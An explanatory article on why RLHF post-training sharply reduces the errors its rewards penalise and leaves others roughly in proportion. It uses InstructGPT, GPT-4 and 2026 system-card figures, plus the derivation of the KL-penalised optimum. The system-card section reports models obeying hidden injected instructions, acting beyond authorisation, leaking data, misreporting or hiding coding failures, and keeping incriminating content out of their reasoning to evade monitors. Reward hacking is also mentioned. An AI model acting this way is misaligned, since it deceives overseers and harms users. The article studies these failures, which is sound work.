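# Why RLHF makes some language-model errors rare and leaves others in place

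## What does RLHF change in a pretrained model, and what is the asymmetry?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. People compare answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. It is part of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a language model after its initial training on text.

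That initial training produces a pretrained model, or base model, which has learned only to predict text and makes many kinds of errors. Post-training makes some of these errors very rare but seems to leave others largely unchanged. A possible explanation is that post-training puts strong pressure against errors that lower the reward and little or none against the rest. "Optimisation asymmetry" describes this idea but is not a settled name for it, and the relevant research appears under other headings, such as reward modelling and hallucination.

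### How a pretrained model comes to err

Pretraining adjusts a network to give more probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, complete or decent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model, gave the right name but continued with other politicians, executive orders and calendar trivia, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

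Imitating human writing also produces errors more harmful than rambling. People write many false things, and a model that fits their writing well will reproduce them. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that the training objective favours. According to its argument, a larger model should produce more of them because it fits the text better. Models reproduce toxic and biased passages for the same reason, and presumably omissions too, since much ordinary writing leaves out the caveat or the contrary case.

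In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a base model will make errors even if every sentence in its training data is true. Their proof uses the model as a classifier, which labels a plausible statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model must generate errors at a rate of at least roughly twice the rate at which this classifier confuses valid statements with errors. The exact bound subtracts one term that is small when a question has far more wrong answers than right ones, and another that is small when the model is well calibrated, as pretraining tends to make it.

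A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a general pattern, for example, so it can give the date reliably only if it learned it in training. The share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text very poorly.

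Other errors occur because the network is poorly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained chat model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. A single base model can therefore have gaps in knowledge, falsehoods learned from its training text, omissions and reasoning errors. Because these have different causes, there is no obvious reason why one remedy should reduce them all equally.

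### Post-training, step by step

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the classic recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which used about 13,000 prompts to train the model to imitate good answers written by hired labellers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that in standard practice only the answer's tokens count. SFT turns a model that continues questions into one that answers them, but it can't directly mark an answer as bad, because every example is one to copy.

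Comparisons supply the missing negative signal. For each of some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked several outputs from the model. These rankings break down into pairs, and the pairs train a reward model, a network that gives any output a single score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives even odds. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. If an error doesn't affect which answer people choose, the comparisons don't record it, whether people missed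 it or didn't mind it. Everything they did mind, from rudeness to a wrong date, is combined into a single score.

Now the language model itself trains against the score. In this role it is the policy, a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from which reinforcement learning starts, usually the one produced by SFT. The KL term measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that copy, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model. The best policy under this objective takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that depends on the reward. The penalty is used partly because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. Lambert describes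 policies that raise their scores with verbose, confident, unhelpful answers (reward hacking).

Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy, which is the language model being trained, generates an answer, and the reward model scores it. Another network estimates the expected score, and the actual score minus this estimate is called the advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. PPO also limits each step. With a typical setting of 0.2, it removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once that probability is 20% above its value when the policy generated the answer.

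Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the extra network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem, two right and two wrong, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If one of the right answers also contains an invented remark about the history of the theorem, it still gets +1. Right answers with such remarks get the same reward as right answers without them, so training does not directly discourage the remarks.

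Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the sampling. It works straight from the pairs, with the loss

−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

where π is the policy's probability for an answer and π_ref the reference model's. The loss falls when the policy raises the chosen answer, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the rejected one. It also falls when both become less probable and the rejected one drops further. Lambert reports that this often happens, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to behaviour the training pairs never covered. The practical effect is not well understood.

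Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps RLHF's algorithms but replaces the reward model with a program. For a sum, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. For code, it runs tests. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails, regardless of how the model produced it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends such rewards wherever a task allows them, because the program gives the same output the same score every time, while a policy can find and exploit flaws in a learned score. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, so reward models are still used for it.

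### What developers use in 2026

Few developers now stop at the three steps of InstructGPT. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from fairly simple instruction tuning to pipelines with many stages, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical methods, with GRPO widely used. RLVR has grown fastest. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developer used RLVR instead of RLHF because a program could check the answer to every prompt in the training set, and a reward model would have added noise that might outweigh the signal.

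Two newer practices affect the asymmetry. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty, so the objective no longer keeps unrewarded behaviour near its starting point. Several also train specialist models and merge them. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained a specialist for each domain with SFT and GRPO, then used on-policy distillation, in which one student model generates text and learns to match the specialists' probabilities on it. Because the student learns from the specialists, it could well pick up errors that their rewards did not penalise. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish full recipes, so any claim about which errors their rewards penalise is partly guesswork.

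### Accuracy and failure mix

A model can change a great deal without its accuracy moving at all. Here are two invented models, each tested on the same 100 factual questions:

| | Right | Invented answer | "I don't know" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing model | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
| Abstaining model | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70% |

The guessing model and the abstaining model have the same accuracy but completely different failure mixes. A model's failure mix is the share of its outputs that falls into each recognisable kind of error, or failure mode. For someone checking a drug dose, this difference is most of what matters. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, the guessing model would score 40 and the abstaining model 70.

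Most tests do not deduct that point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, the abstaining model would lose nothing by guessing, and some of its 30 guesses would probably be right. A developer who trains towards that kind of score can raise accuracy and worsen the mix of failures in the same run. Training can also improve the mix while lowering accuracy, so a claim about which errors post-training removes needs figures for each kind of error rather than a single accuracy score.

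### The claim, weak and strong

A penalised error is one that lowers the reward in the training actually carried out, whether or not anyone meant it to. An unpenalised error is one that receives the same reward as a good output in that training. These definitions have to be independent of the results, because if "penalised" just meant "became rarer", the asymmetry would be true by definition.

The claim has three parts, and each could be wrong separately. The first is that penalised errors fall steeply. An error that stayed common after long training against it would be evidence against this. The second is that unpenalised errors fall less, or not at all. This would be wrong if, for example, training against rude answers regularly reduced false ones by as much. The third is that reliability is therefore concentrated where developers apply the reward, by task and prompt as well as by kind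 of error. This could be false even if the first two parts were true, because penalising arithmetic errors in school problems might also make them rare in tax advice, which the training never covered.

Ouyang and colleagues found the kind of uneven improvement that suggests the asymmetry. On tasks where answers should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. These results fit the claim but are weak evidence for it, because the percentages do not measure how much each kind of error lowered the reward. The labellers may seldom have seen biased answers, or the reward model may have penalised bias but training failed to reduce it.

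The weak form of the asymmetry is that post-training tends to reduce penalised errors more than unpenalised ones, which allows for many exceptions and for effects that spill over to unpenalised errors. The strong form is that post-training leaves everything else as it was after pretraining. If the strong form were true, one could predict the finished model's rates of unpenalised errors by measuring the base model, whereas under the weak form one would have to measure the finished model as well.

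There are reasons to doubt the strong form. SFT imitates whole answers, so it can shift habits that no reward singles out. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages that were very rare in its fine-tuning data. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well, but matched it less well after reinforcement learning. However, Lambert points out that Tülu 3's final stage of reinforcement learning used only mathematics prompts and left the model's other abilities largely unchanged. That is closer to what the strong form predicts, although steady scores on a broad set of tests could hide a change in which errors the model makes. The evidence has to be checked against both forms, since a result that refutes the strong one may not refute the weak one.

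## Do models before and after post-training show this pattern?

The clearest test of the asymmetry would be to count each kind of error on the same prompts before and after post-training a single pretrained model. Few developers publish anything close to this. Most compare their finished model with their previous finished model instead. Two OpenAI reports from 2022 and 2023 come closest. Although they cover models that are long out of date, they give useful before-and-after figures for separate kinds of error.

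### InstructGPT, 2022

InstructGPT clearly succeeded at what its training rewarded. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Labellers even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But some kinds of error changed in frequency much more than others.

On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, labellers could probably catch made-up content fairly easily by checking it against that text. Yet the rate only halved, and one answer in five still contained made-up content, so the error did not become rare. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 by one summary, though Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement small but significant in their detailed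 results. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

Whether InstructGPT was more or less toxic than GPT-3 depended almost entirely on the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models 1,729 text openings from a standard toxicity dataset and had both people and an automatic scorer rate the continuations. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, about as toxic without that request, and much more toxic when asked for toxic text. Training seems to have made the model better at following instructions, which labellers mostly rewarded, so toxicity fell only when the instructions asked for respectful text. The model that had only supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic of all, possibly because its outputs were very short or garbled.

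The test for social bias used pairs of sentences that differ in a stereotype. An unbiased model would assign both sentences equal probability. InstructGPT came no closer to this than GPT-3, and it did worse when instructed to be respectful. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias. The instructed models seemed more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices were stereotyped.

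Some errors became more common after post-training. InstructGPT's first version did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning, which lifted the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag but not on the other three. A stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, worked less well because it reduced reward a lot and never fully restored the reading scores.

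Two other failures show that a reward can affect errors in different ways. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused this by telling labellers to reward humility. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. They suspect the training set contained too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to reject them.

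These results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the asymmetry. They fit the weak form better, but they are weak evidence without a measure of how much each error reduced the reward.

### GPT-4, 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is clearer about which errors the training penalised. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a written rubric and had it sort answers into categories, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, or an answer with disallowed content. These labels supplied an extra reward during reinforcement learning, which the model being trained earned for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing safe ones. Answering a harmful request was therefore a penalised error in the strict sense, whether or not it later became rarer.

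GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. On a toxicity test, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. But the two models were pretrained separately, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the new penalties and how much from a better base model.

OpenAI compared GPT-4 with its base model on a set of multiple-choice exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that the ability to pass exams comes mainly from pretraining. Scores on individual exams changed more than the average. On the AMC 12, a school mathematics contest, the score rose from 20% to 32%, but that is only three more correct answers out of 25. Microeconomics fell from 90% to about 77%, or four questions out of 30. The drop on a medical self-assessment,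 from 77.9% to 74.7%, is harder to dismiss as chance because that test has 1,080 questions.

An unchanged average fits the idea that post-training doesn't fill gaps in knowledge. Labellers would presumably mark down a wrong answer they recognised, but that doesn't supply a fact the model never learned. On TruthfulQA, however, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding popular falsehoods, and it improved greatly after RLHF. This may be because the base model often had the right answer available but repeated the popular one because people write it so often. OpenAI did not check whether its post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test.

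The plots mentioned earlier show that calibration got worse. To measure it, OpenAI took multiple-choice questions from many subjects, grouped the answer options by the probability the model gave them, and checked how often the options in each group were right. In a well-calibrated model, options that get a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. A reward computed from the text of an answer doesn't measure these probabilities, so it's not surprising that they drifted. This makes the model's confidence less useful as a warning of error, and neither the exam average nor the toxicity rate would reveal the change.

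### Wrong answers in place of avoided ones

The OpenAI reports count errors but don't cover what the model could have done instead. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, September 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared earlier and later models from several families and sorted the responses into right answers, wrong answers and avoided questions.

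The later models were more accurate. But OODA Loop, a technology news site, reported that wrong answers made up a larger share of the responses that were not accurate, because the models avoided fewer questions. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia commenting on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, said the later models gave plausible but incorrect answers where a model might have declined to answer.

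Wrong answers can make up a larger share of a model's failures even when there are fewer of them. Suppose an early model answers 40 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 25 wrong and avoids 35, while its successor answers 75 correctly, gets 22 wrong and avoids 3. Wrong answers have fallen slightly, but their share of the questions not answered correctly has risen from 42% to 88%. The second model is more useful overall, but users can no longer rely on it to avoid questions it can't answer correctly.

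Zhou and colleagues also found that the models did better on tasks that people find easy, but still made errors on even the easiest ones. This matters because people tend to check answers to hard questions and trust answers to easy ones.

The pattern is roughly what we would expect from the asymmetry if raters dislike evasive replies and miss many plausible mistakes, since training would then penalise avoidance and wrong answers would replace it. The study can't establish this, though, because the later models were both larger and more heavily post-trained, and the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Some of the early avoidance was probably also just a failure to engage with the question, which isn't worth preserving. Post-training can also have the opposite effect. When the prompt told InstructGPT to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, it was better than GPT-3 at withholding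 an answer to avoid a falsehood.

In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They call these examples anecdotal, and because they picked them to show the problems, the examples don't show how common the problems are.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures something very similar on current models. It scores models on accuracy at recalling facts and on non-hallucination, which depends on how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined or admitted ignorance. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy, fifteenth for non-hallucination, and first on the overall index, which balances the two. The ranking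 shows that the most accurate model in 2026 can still be far from the best at declining questions it can't answer correctly. It can't show that post-training produced this mix of failures, because the test includes no base version of Fable 5.

### Errors on improbable text

A base model learns to predict likely text, so one would expect it to do worse when the right answer is an unlikely string of words. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show...* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this weakness persists in o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering.

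One task was to decode a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A program that applied the decoding rule would do equally well whether the hidden message was an ordinary sentence or an odd one. o1-preview correctly decoded 92% of the messages that were very probable English and 47% of those that were very improbable. It also tended to do worse on improbable answers when it had to decode Pig Latin, reverse a list of words, or swap certain words with the ones before them. It wrote more hidden reasoning on the improbable cases, which suggests that they were harder for it even when it succeeded.

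McCoy and colleagues then compared common tasks with rare versions of them, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Earlier models did far worse on at least some of the rare versions. o1-preview scored 100% on ordinary acronyms and 99.9% on the second-letter kind, but a test on which a model gets nearly everything right can't show much of a difference. When they made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1-preview sorted them substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

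So a habit from pretraining weakened but did not disappear. Whether this supports the asymmetry depends on o1's training tasks, which OpenAI has not published. If they included ciphers with improbable answers, a checking program would have penalised those errors like any others, and 47% accuracy would count against the claim that penalised errors fall steeply. If they did not, the result is about how far training on some problems carries over to others. McCoy and colleagues also had no base version of o1 to test, and they infer its training in text prediction from how such models are usually made. The accuracy figures describe a model from 2024 and shouldn't be taken as error rates for current ones.

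### System cards in 2026

The leading companies now publish a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. These cards contain far more detail on individual failures than the GPT-4 report did, but they compare a model with its predecessor. One table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has rows labelled "Base Model", but the label refers to the finished model without an added policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

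OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The table below compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on failures that OpenAI's training penalised or that closely resemble penalised ones.

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Gave in to malicious instructions hidden in other content (OpenAI's attacks) | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gave in at least once in 15 attempts (Gray Swan's attacks) | 27.0% | 8.5% |
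| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Made an unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 4.3% |

Every rate in the table fell, most of them by more than two-thirds, which is good evidence that developers can now make targeted failures much rarer. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, and on its own tests of hidden instructions the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth. On attacks collected by Gray Swan, an outside testing company, it fell to about a third. The two tests use different scales, so the gap between these results may be smaller than it looks. The test closest to daily work showed a smaller improvement than any in the table. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour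 as Sol.

The planted-target test gives some evidence of how far training spreads to new situations, which a later section covers. OpenAI did not train on such traps, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The 0% result suggests that the effect of those penalties carried over, at least to a test with two planted targets.

Hallucination rates are harder to compare with these figures. OpenAI reports that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than Sol, but it gives the rates only in a chart. The PDF version of the card has about one page on hallucinations and 23 on alignment. Companies tend to measure most carefully the failures they trained against, so outsiders have more precise figures for those failures than for others.

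The hallucination test is also biased in Astra's favour, because it uses conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, with no overlap beyond chance. On a test made up only of questions the first model got wrong, the first will fail every question and the second will fail 10%, so the second will appear ten times better even though the two are equally accurate. The distortion here is surely smaller, since real models share many of their errors and not every reported error came from Sol. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem with its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse), which it built to work against earlier models.

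Health answers allow a rough comparison, since they reflect a less targeted kind of quality. HealthBench Professional scores replies to clinicians against lists of what a good answer should contain, so omissions lose points. Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 after an adjustment for length, against 60.5 for Sol. On the original HealthBench, the gain was 1.3 points. These gains are modest next to the falls in the table, though a rubric score isn't an error rate. OpenAI also thinks the older test is close to the point where noise hides any progress.

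At least one property got worse from Sol to Astra. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, which makes misbehaviour harder to detect. OpenAI found this mostly in tests where the model was told to evade its monitors.

Anthropic's cards show less uniform progress on the failures it trains against. When Anthropic tested its coding tool on cybersecurity requests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. This tradeoff can be avoided. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 keeps a high rate of harmless responses with one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models, and OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both measures.

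Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in Anthropic's app, and was still working on a fix in training. Someone who tested the app before and after the prompt change would have seen the problems lessen and might have credited post-training, even though the network had not changed.

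Sonnet 5 also hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic. We can't count this as an unpenalised error falling by itself, because *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists reducing hallucination among that model's core training objectives. For the 2026 models, it is no longer safe to assume, as one perhaps could in 2022, that training mostly misses invented facts. The public documents don't show which invented facts the reward penalises.

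The cards also cannot show whether post-training caused an improvement. OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra ran from the choice of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and any of these changes could have made a failure rarer. Results also depend on test conditions. OpenAI gave Sol's rate of going beyond its authorised target as 48% in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and as 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort in the card, for what appears to be the same test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

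Improvements may also be lost from one version to the next. Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra in coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) summarises a news report that OpenAI's own tests found GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the headline doesn't identify the model OpenAI compared it with. If it was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had measured, published and reduced a failure that then partly returned within about ten weeks.

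## Why does a penalty shrink one error and leave the rest in proportion?

The before-and-after figures show uneven improvement, but they don't show how much each error lowered the reward. In a mathematical model, we can set that amount and calculate its effect, which we can do exactly for training with a KL penalty. An error's odds fall exponentially with the amount it lowers the reward, while outputs with equal rewards keep the odds they had against each other in the reference model.

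### The best policy under a KL penalty

To find the policy that maximises the RLHF objective, take a single prompt and treat the policy as a list of probabilities π(y), one for each possible output y. The quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where r(y) is the reward, the second sum is the KL divergence and the probabilities must add up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for such a constraint, turns this into one equation per output:

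r(y) − β(log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Only r(y), π(y) and π_ref(y) differ from one output to the next. Solving for π(y), and writing the prompt x back in, gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this short derivation. Any other policy does worse on the objective, by β times its KL divergence from π*.

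Mathematicians call this exponential tilting. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces it to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975. For language models, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the reference model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. If two outputs have the same reward, the evidence doesn't favour either, so the prior odds between them don't change.

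*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from the same formula. DPO therefore aims at the same kind of optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and the results below apply to it too, at least in theory.

### What happens to the odds

Dividing the formula for one output, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

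If a and b have equal rewards, the last factor is 1 and their odds do not change. If a is an error and a penalty makes its reward Δ lower than b's, its odds against b are multiplied by exp(−Δ/β). A penalty of β cuts them to 37% of their old value, and a penalty of 5β cuts them to 0.7%.

The odds that stay the same are the reference model's, and SFT may already have changed how often that model makes each error. So even if reinforcement learning followed the formula perfectly, the pretrained model alone wouldn't be enough to predict the finished model's errors, though the strong form of the asymmetry requires that it be enough.

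As Rafailov and colleagues point out, the best policy depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. A penalty therefore works by moving probability to other answers. If nearly every answer the reference model would give contains the same mistake, the penalty lowers the reward of nearly every answer by the same amount, and the mistake stays common unless the penalty is very large.

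### A worked example

Suppose a reference model answers a prompt correctly 60% of the time and gives a toxic answer 10% of the time, a subtly false one 20% and an incomplete one 10%. The reward is 5β lower for toxic answers than for the other three kinds, which all get the same reward. The penalty multiplies the toxic share by exp(−5), or about 0.0067, which leaves 0.067%. The four shares now add up to 90.067%, so we divide each by that total. The last column of the table shows the shares when correct answers also get a small bonus of 0.5β.

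| Answer | Reference model | Penalty on toxicity | Same penalty, plus a bonus for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 66.6% | 76.7% |
| Toxic | 10% | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| Subtly false | 20% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Incomplete | 10% | 11.1% | 7.8% |

With the penalty alone, toxicity almost disappears and accuracy rises by nearly seven points, although the reward doesn't favour correct answers over false ones. But false and incomplete answers also become more common. Probabilities must sum to one, so when toxic answers become less likely, the other three kinds of answer become more likely and keep their old ratio of 6 to 2 to 1.

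Filtering gives almost the same result and may be easier to picture. Suppose a program draws three answers from the reference model and picks at random from the non-toxic ones. It returns a toxic answer only if all three are toxic, which happens 0.1% of the time. Otherwise it returns a random non-toxic answer, and two in nine of those are false. This is a simple case of best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues describe conditions under which best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution, though it may not when n is small.

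The bonus in the last column multiplies the weight of correct answers by about 1.65, which brings false answers below the 20% they started at. False answers now receive less reward than correct ones, so they are penalised, but only weakly. They fall by less than a quarter, while toxicity ends up about 190 times rarer than in the reference model. Bringing false answers down to 2% would take a bonus of about 2.8β. False answers remain exactly twice as common as incomplete ones because both receive the same reward.

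Real RLHF probably resembles the last column more than the middle one, since raters notice some mistakes. A later section covers how many they notice, and therefore how large Δ is for a false or incomplete answer.

The example also assumes that all answers of one kind earn the same reward, but in practice their scores vary. Suppose half of the false answers score β above the correct ones, perhaps because they sound confident, and half score β below. False and correct answers then earn the same average reward, yet the weight of the false answers rises by 54%, because exponential tilting raises the weight of the high-scoring answers by more than it lowers the weight of the low-scoring ones. The confident false answers also end up 7.4 times as common as the other false answers, though the two groups were equally common at first. An error can therefore become more common and harder to spot even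 when its average reward is no higher than that of a correct answer.

### Rare but never impossible

The factor exp(−Δ/β) stays above zero however large the penalty is. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy gives some probability to every output the reference model could produce. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the toxic answers in the example can become as rare as we like but can't disappear.

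Once the error is rare, each further tenfold reduction needs an additional penalty of β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. A penalty of 5β leaves toxicity at 0.07%, 7.3β brings it to 0.007%, and about 11.6β would bring it to one answer in a million. The penalty has to grow only with the logarithm of the reduction, which helps explain how training can make a consistently penalised error very rare.

If an error must never occur, filtering the model's outputs is more direct than penalizing the error. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must not curse. Setting the probability of every text with a curse word to zero leaves all other texts in their original proportions, as a very large penalty would.

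How rare a penalised error becomes also depends on how often the prompt drew it from the reference model. With a penalty of 5β, a prompt that drew toxic answers 10% of the time now draws them 0.07% of the time. The rate falls from 90% to 5.7% for a second prompt, and only from 99% to 40% for a third. The average rate can be low even when a few prompts like the last two remain. Dymetman makes a similar point about rewards of 0 or 1. For 90% of answers to pass, β has to be about 0.45 if half of the reference model's answers pass, and about 0.23 if only a tenth do.

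Developers could instead lower β, which strengthens every penalty at once but also magnifies small, meaningless differences in score. A learned reward model almost never gives two answers the same score. With β at 1, a stray difference of 0.1 points changes the odds between them by a factor of 1.1. With β at 0.1 the factor is 2.7, and with β at 0.01 it is about 22,000. The odds are therefore preserved only if β is large compared with the noise in the reward model.

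According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the best policy itself tends to concentrate on few outputs when the KL penalty is weak, and it can also do so when many outputs earn the same reward. This is compatible with the preserved odds, because if the reference model gives one of several equally rewarded answers a much higher probability than the others, the best policy will too.

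### How far real training follows the formula

The formula describes an ideal policy that can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. A neural network can't do this, because the same parameters produce all its answers. An update that makes toxic answers less likely on one prompt also changes the answers to other prompts, and may change how often those answers are false. Training may also fail to find the best policy the network could represent.

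Dymetman showed how much this can matter with a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model generated sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence earned a reward of 1 if its first and last tokens matched, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. Each token depended only on the one before it, so the model couldn't learn the rule properly.

Training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token when β was 0.2, and on one sequence when β was 0.1. If the passing sequences had kept their original odds, the six that contain more than one distinct token would have had about 49% between them.

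The model learned to earn the reward but did not preserve the odds between equally rewarded outputs. The model's simplicity doesn't fully explain this, because a version that could represent the ideal policy also collapsed when training started from the reference model with a small β. It collapsed much less when training started from a policy already trained with a larger β. We can't infer the size of the effect in a real language model from a toy model with 27 outputs. But the experiment suggests that the fall in penalised errors is more robust than the preservation of proportions among the other outputs, and that the rates of unpenalised errors may rise or fall substantially.

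Developers also rarely train all the way to the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the KL divergence reaches a set limit. Stopping early leaves the policy short of the optimum, so even a heavily penalised error may be more common than the formula predicts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) adds that real systems estimate the KL term from samples and clip it, and that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on.

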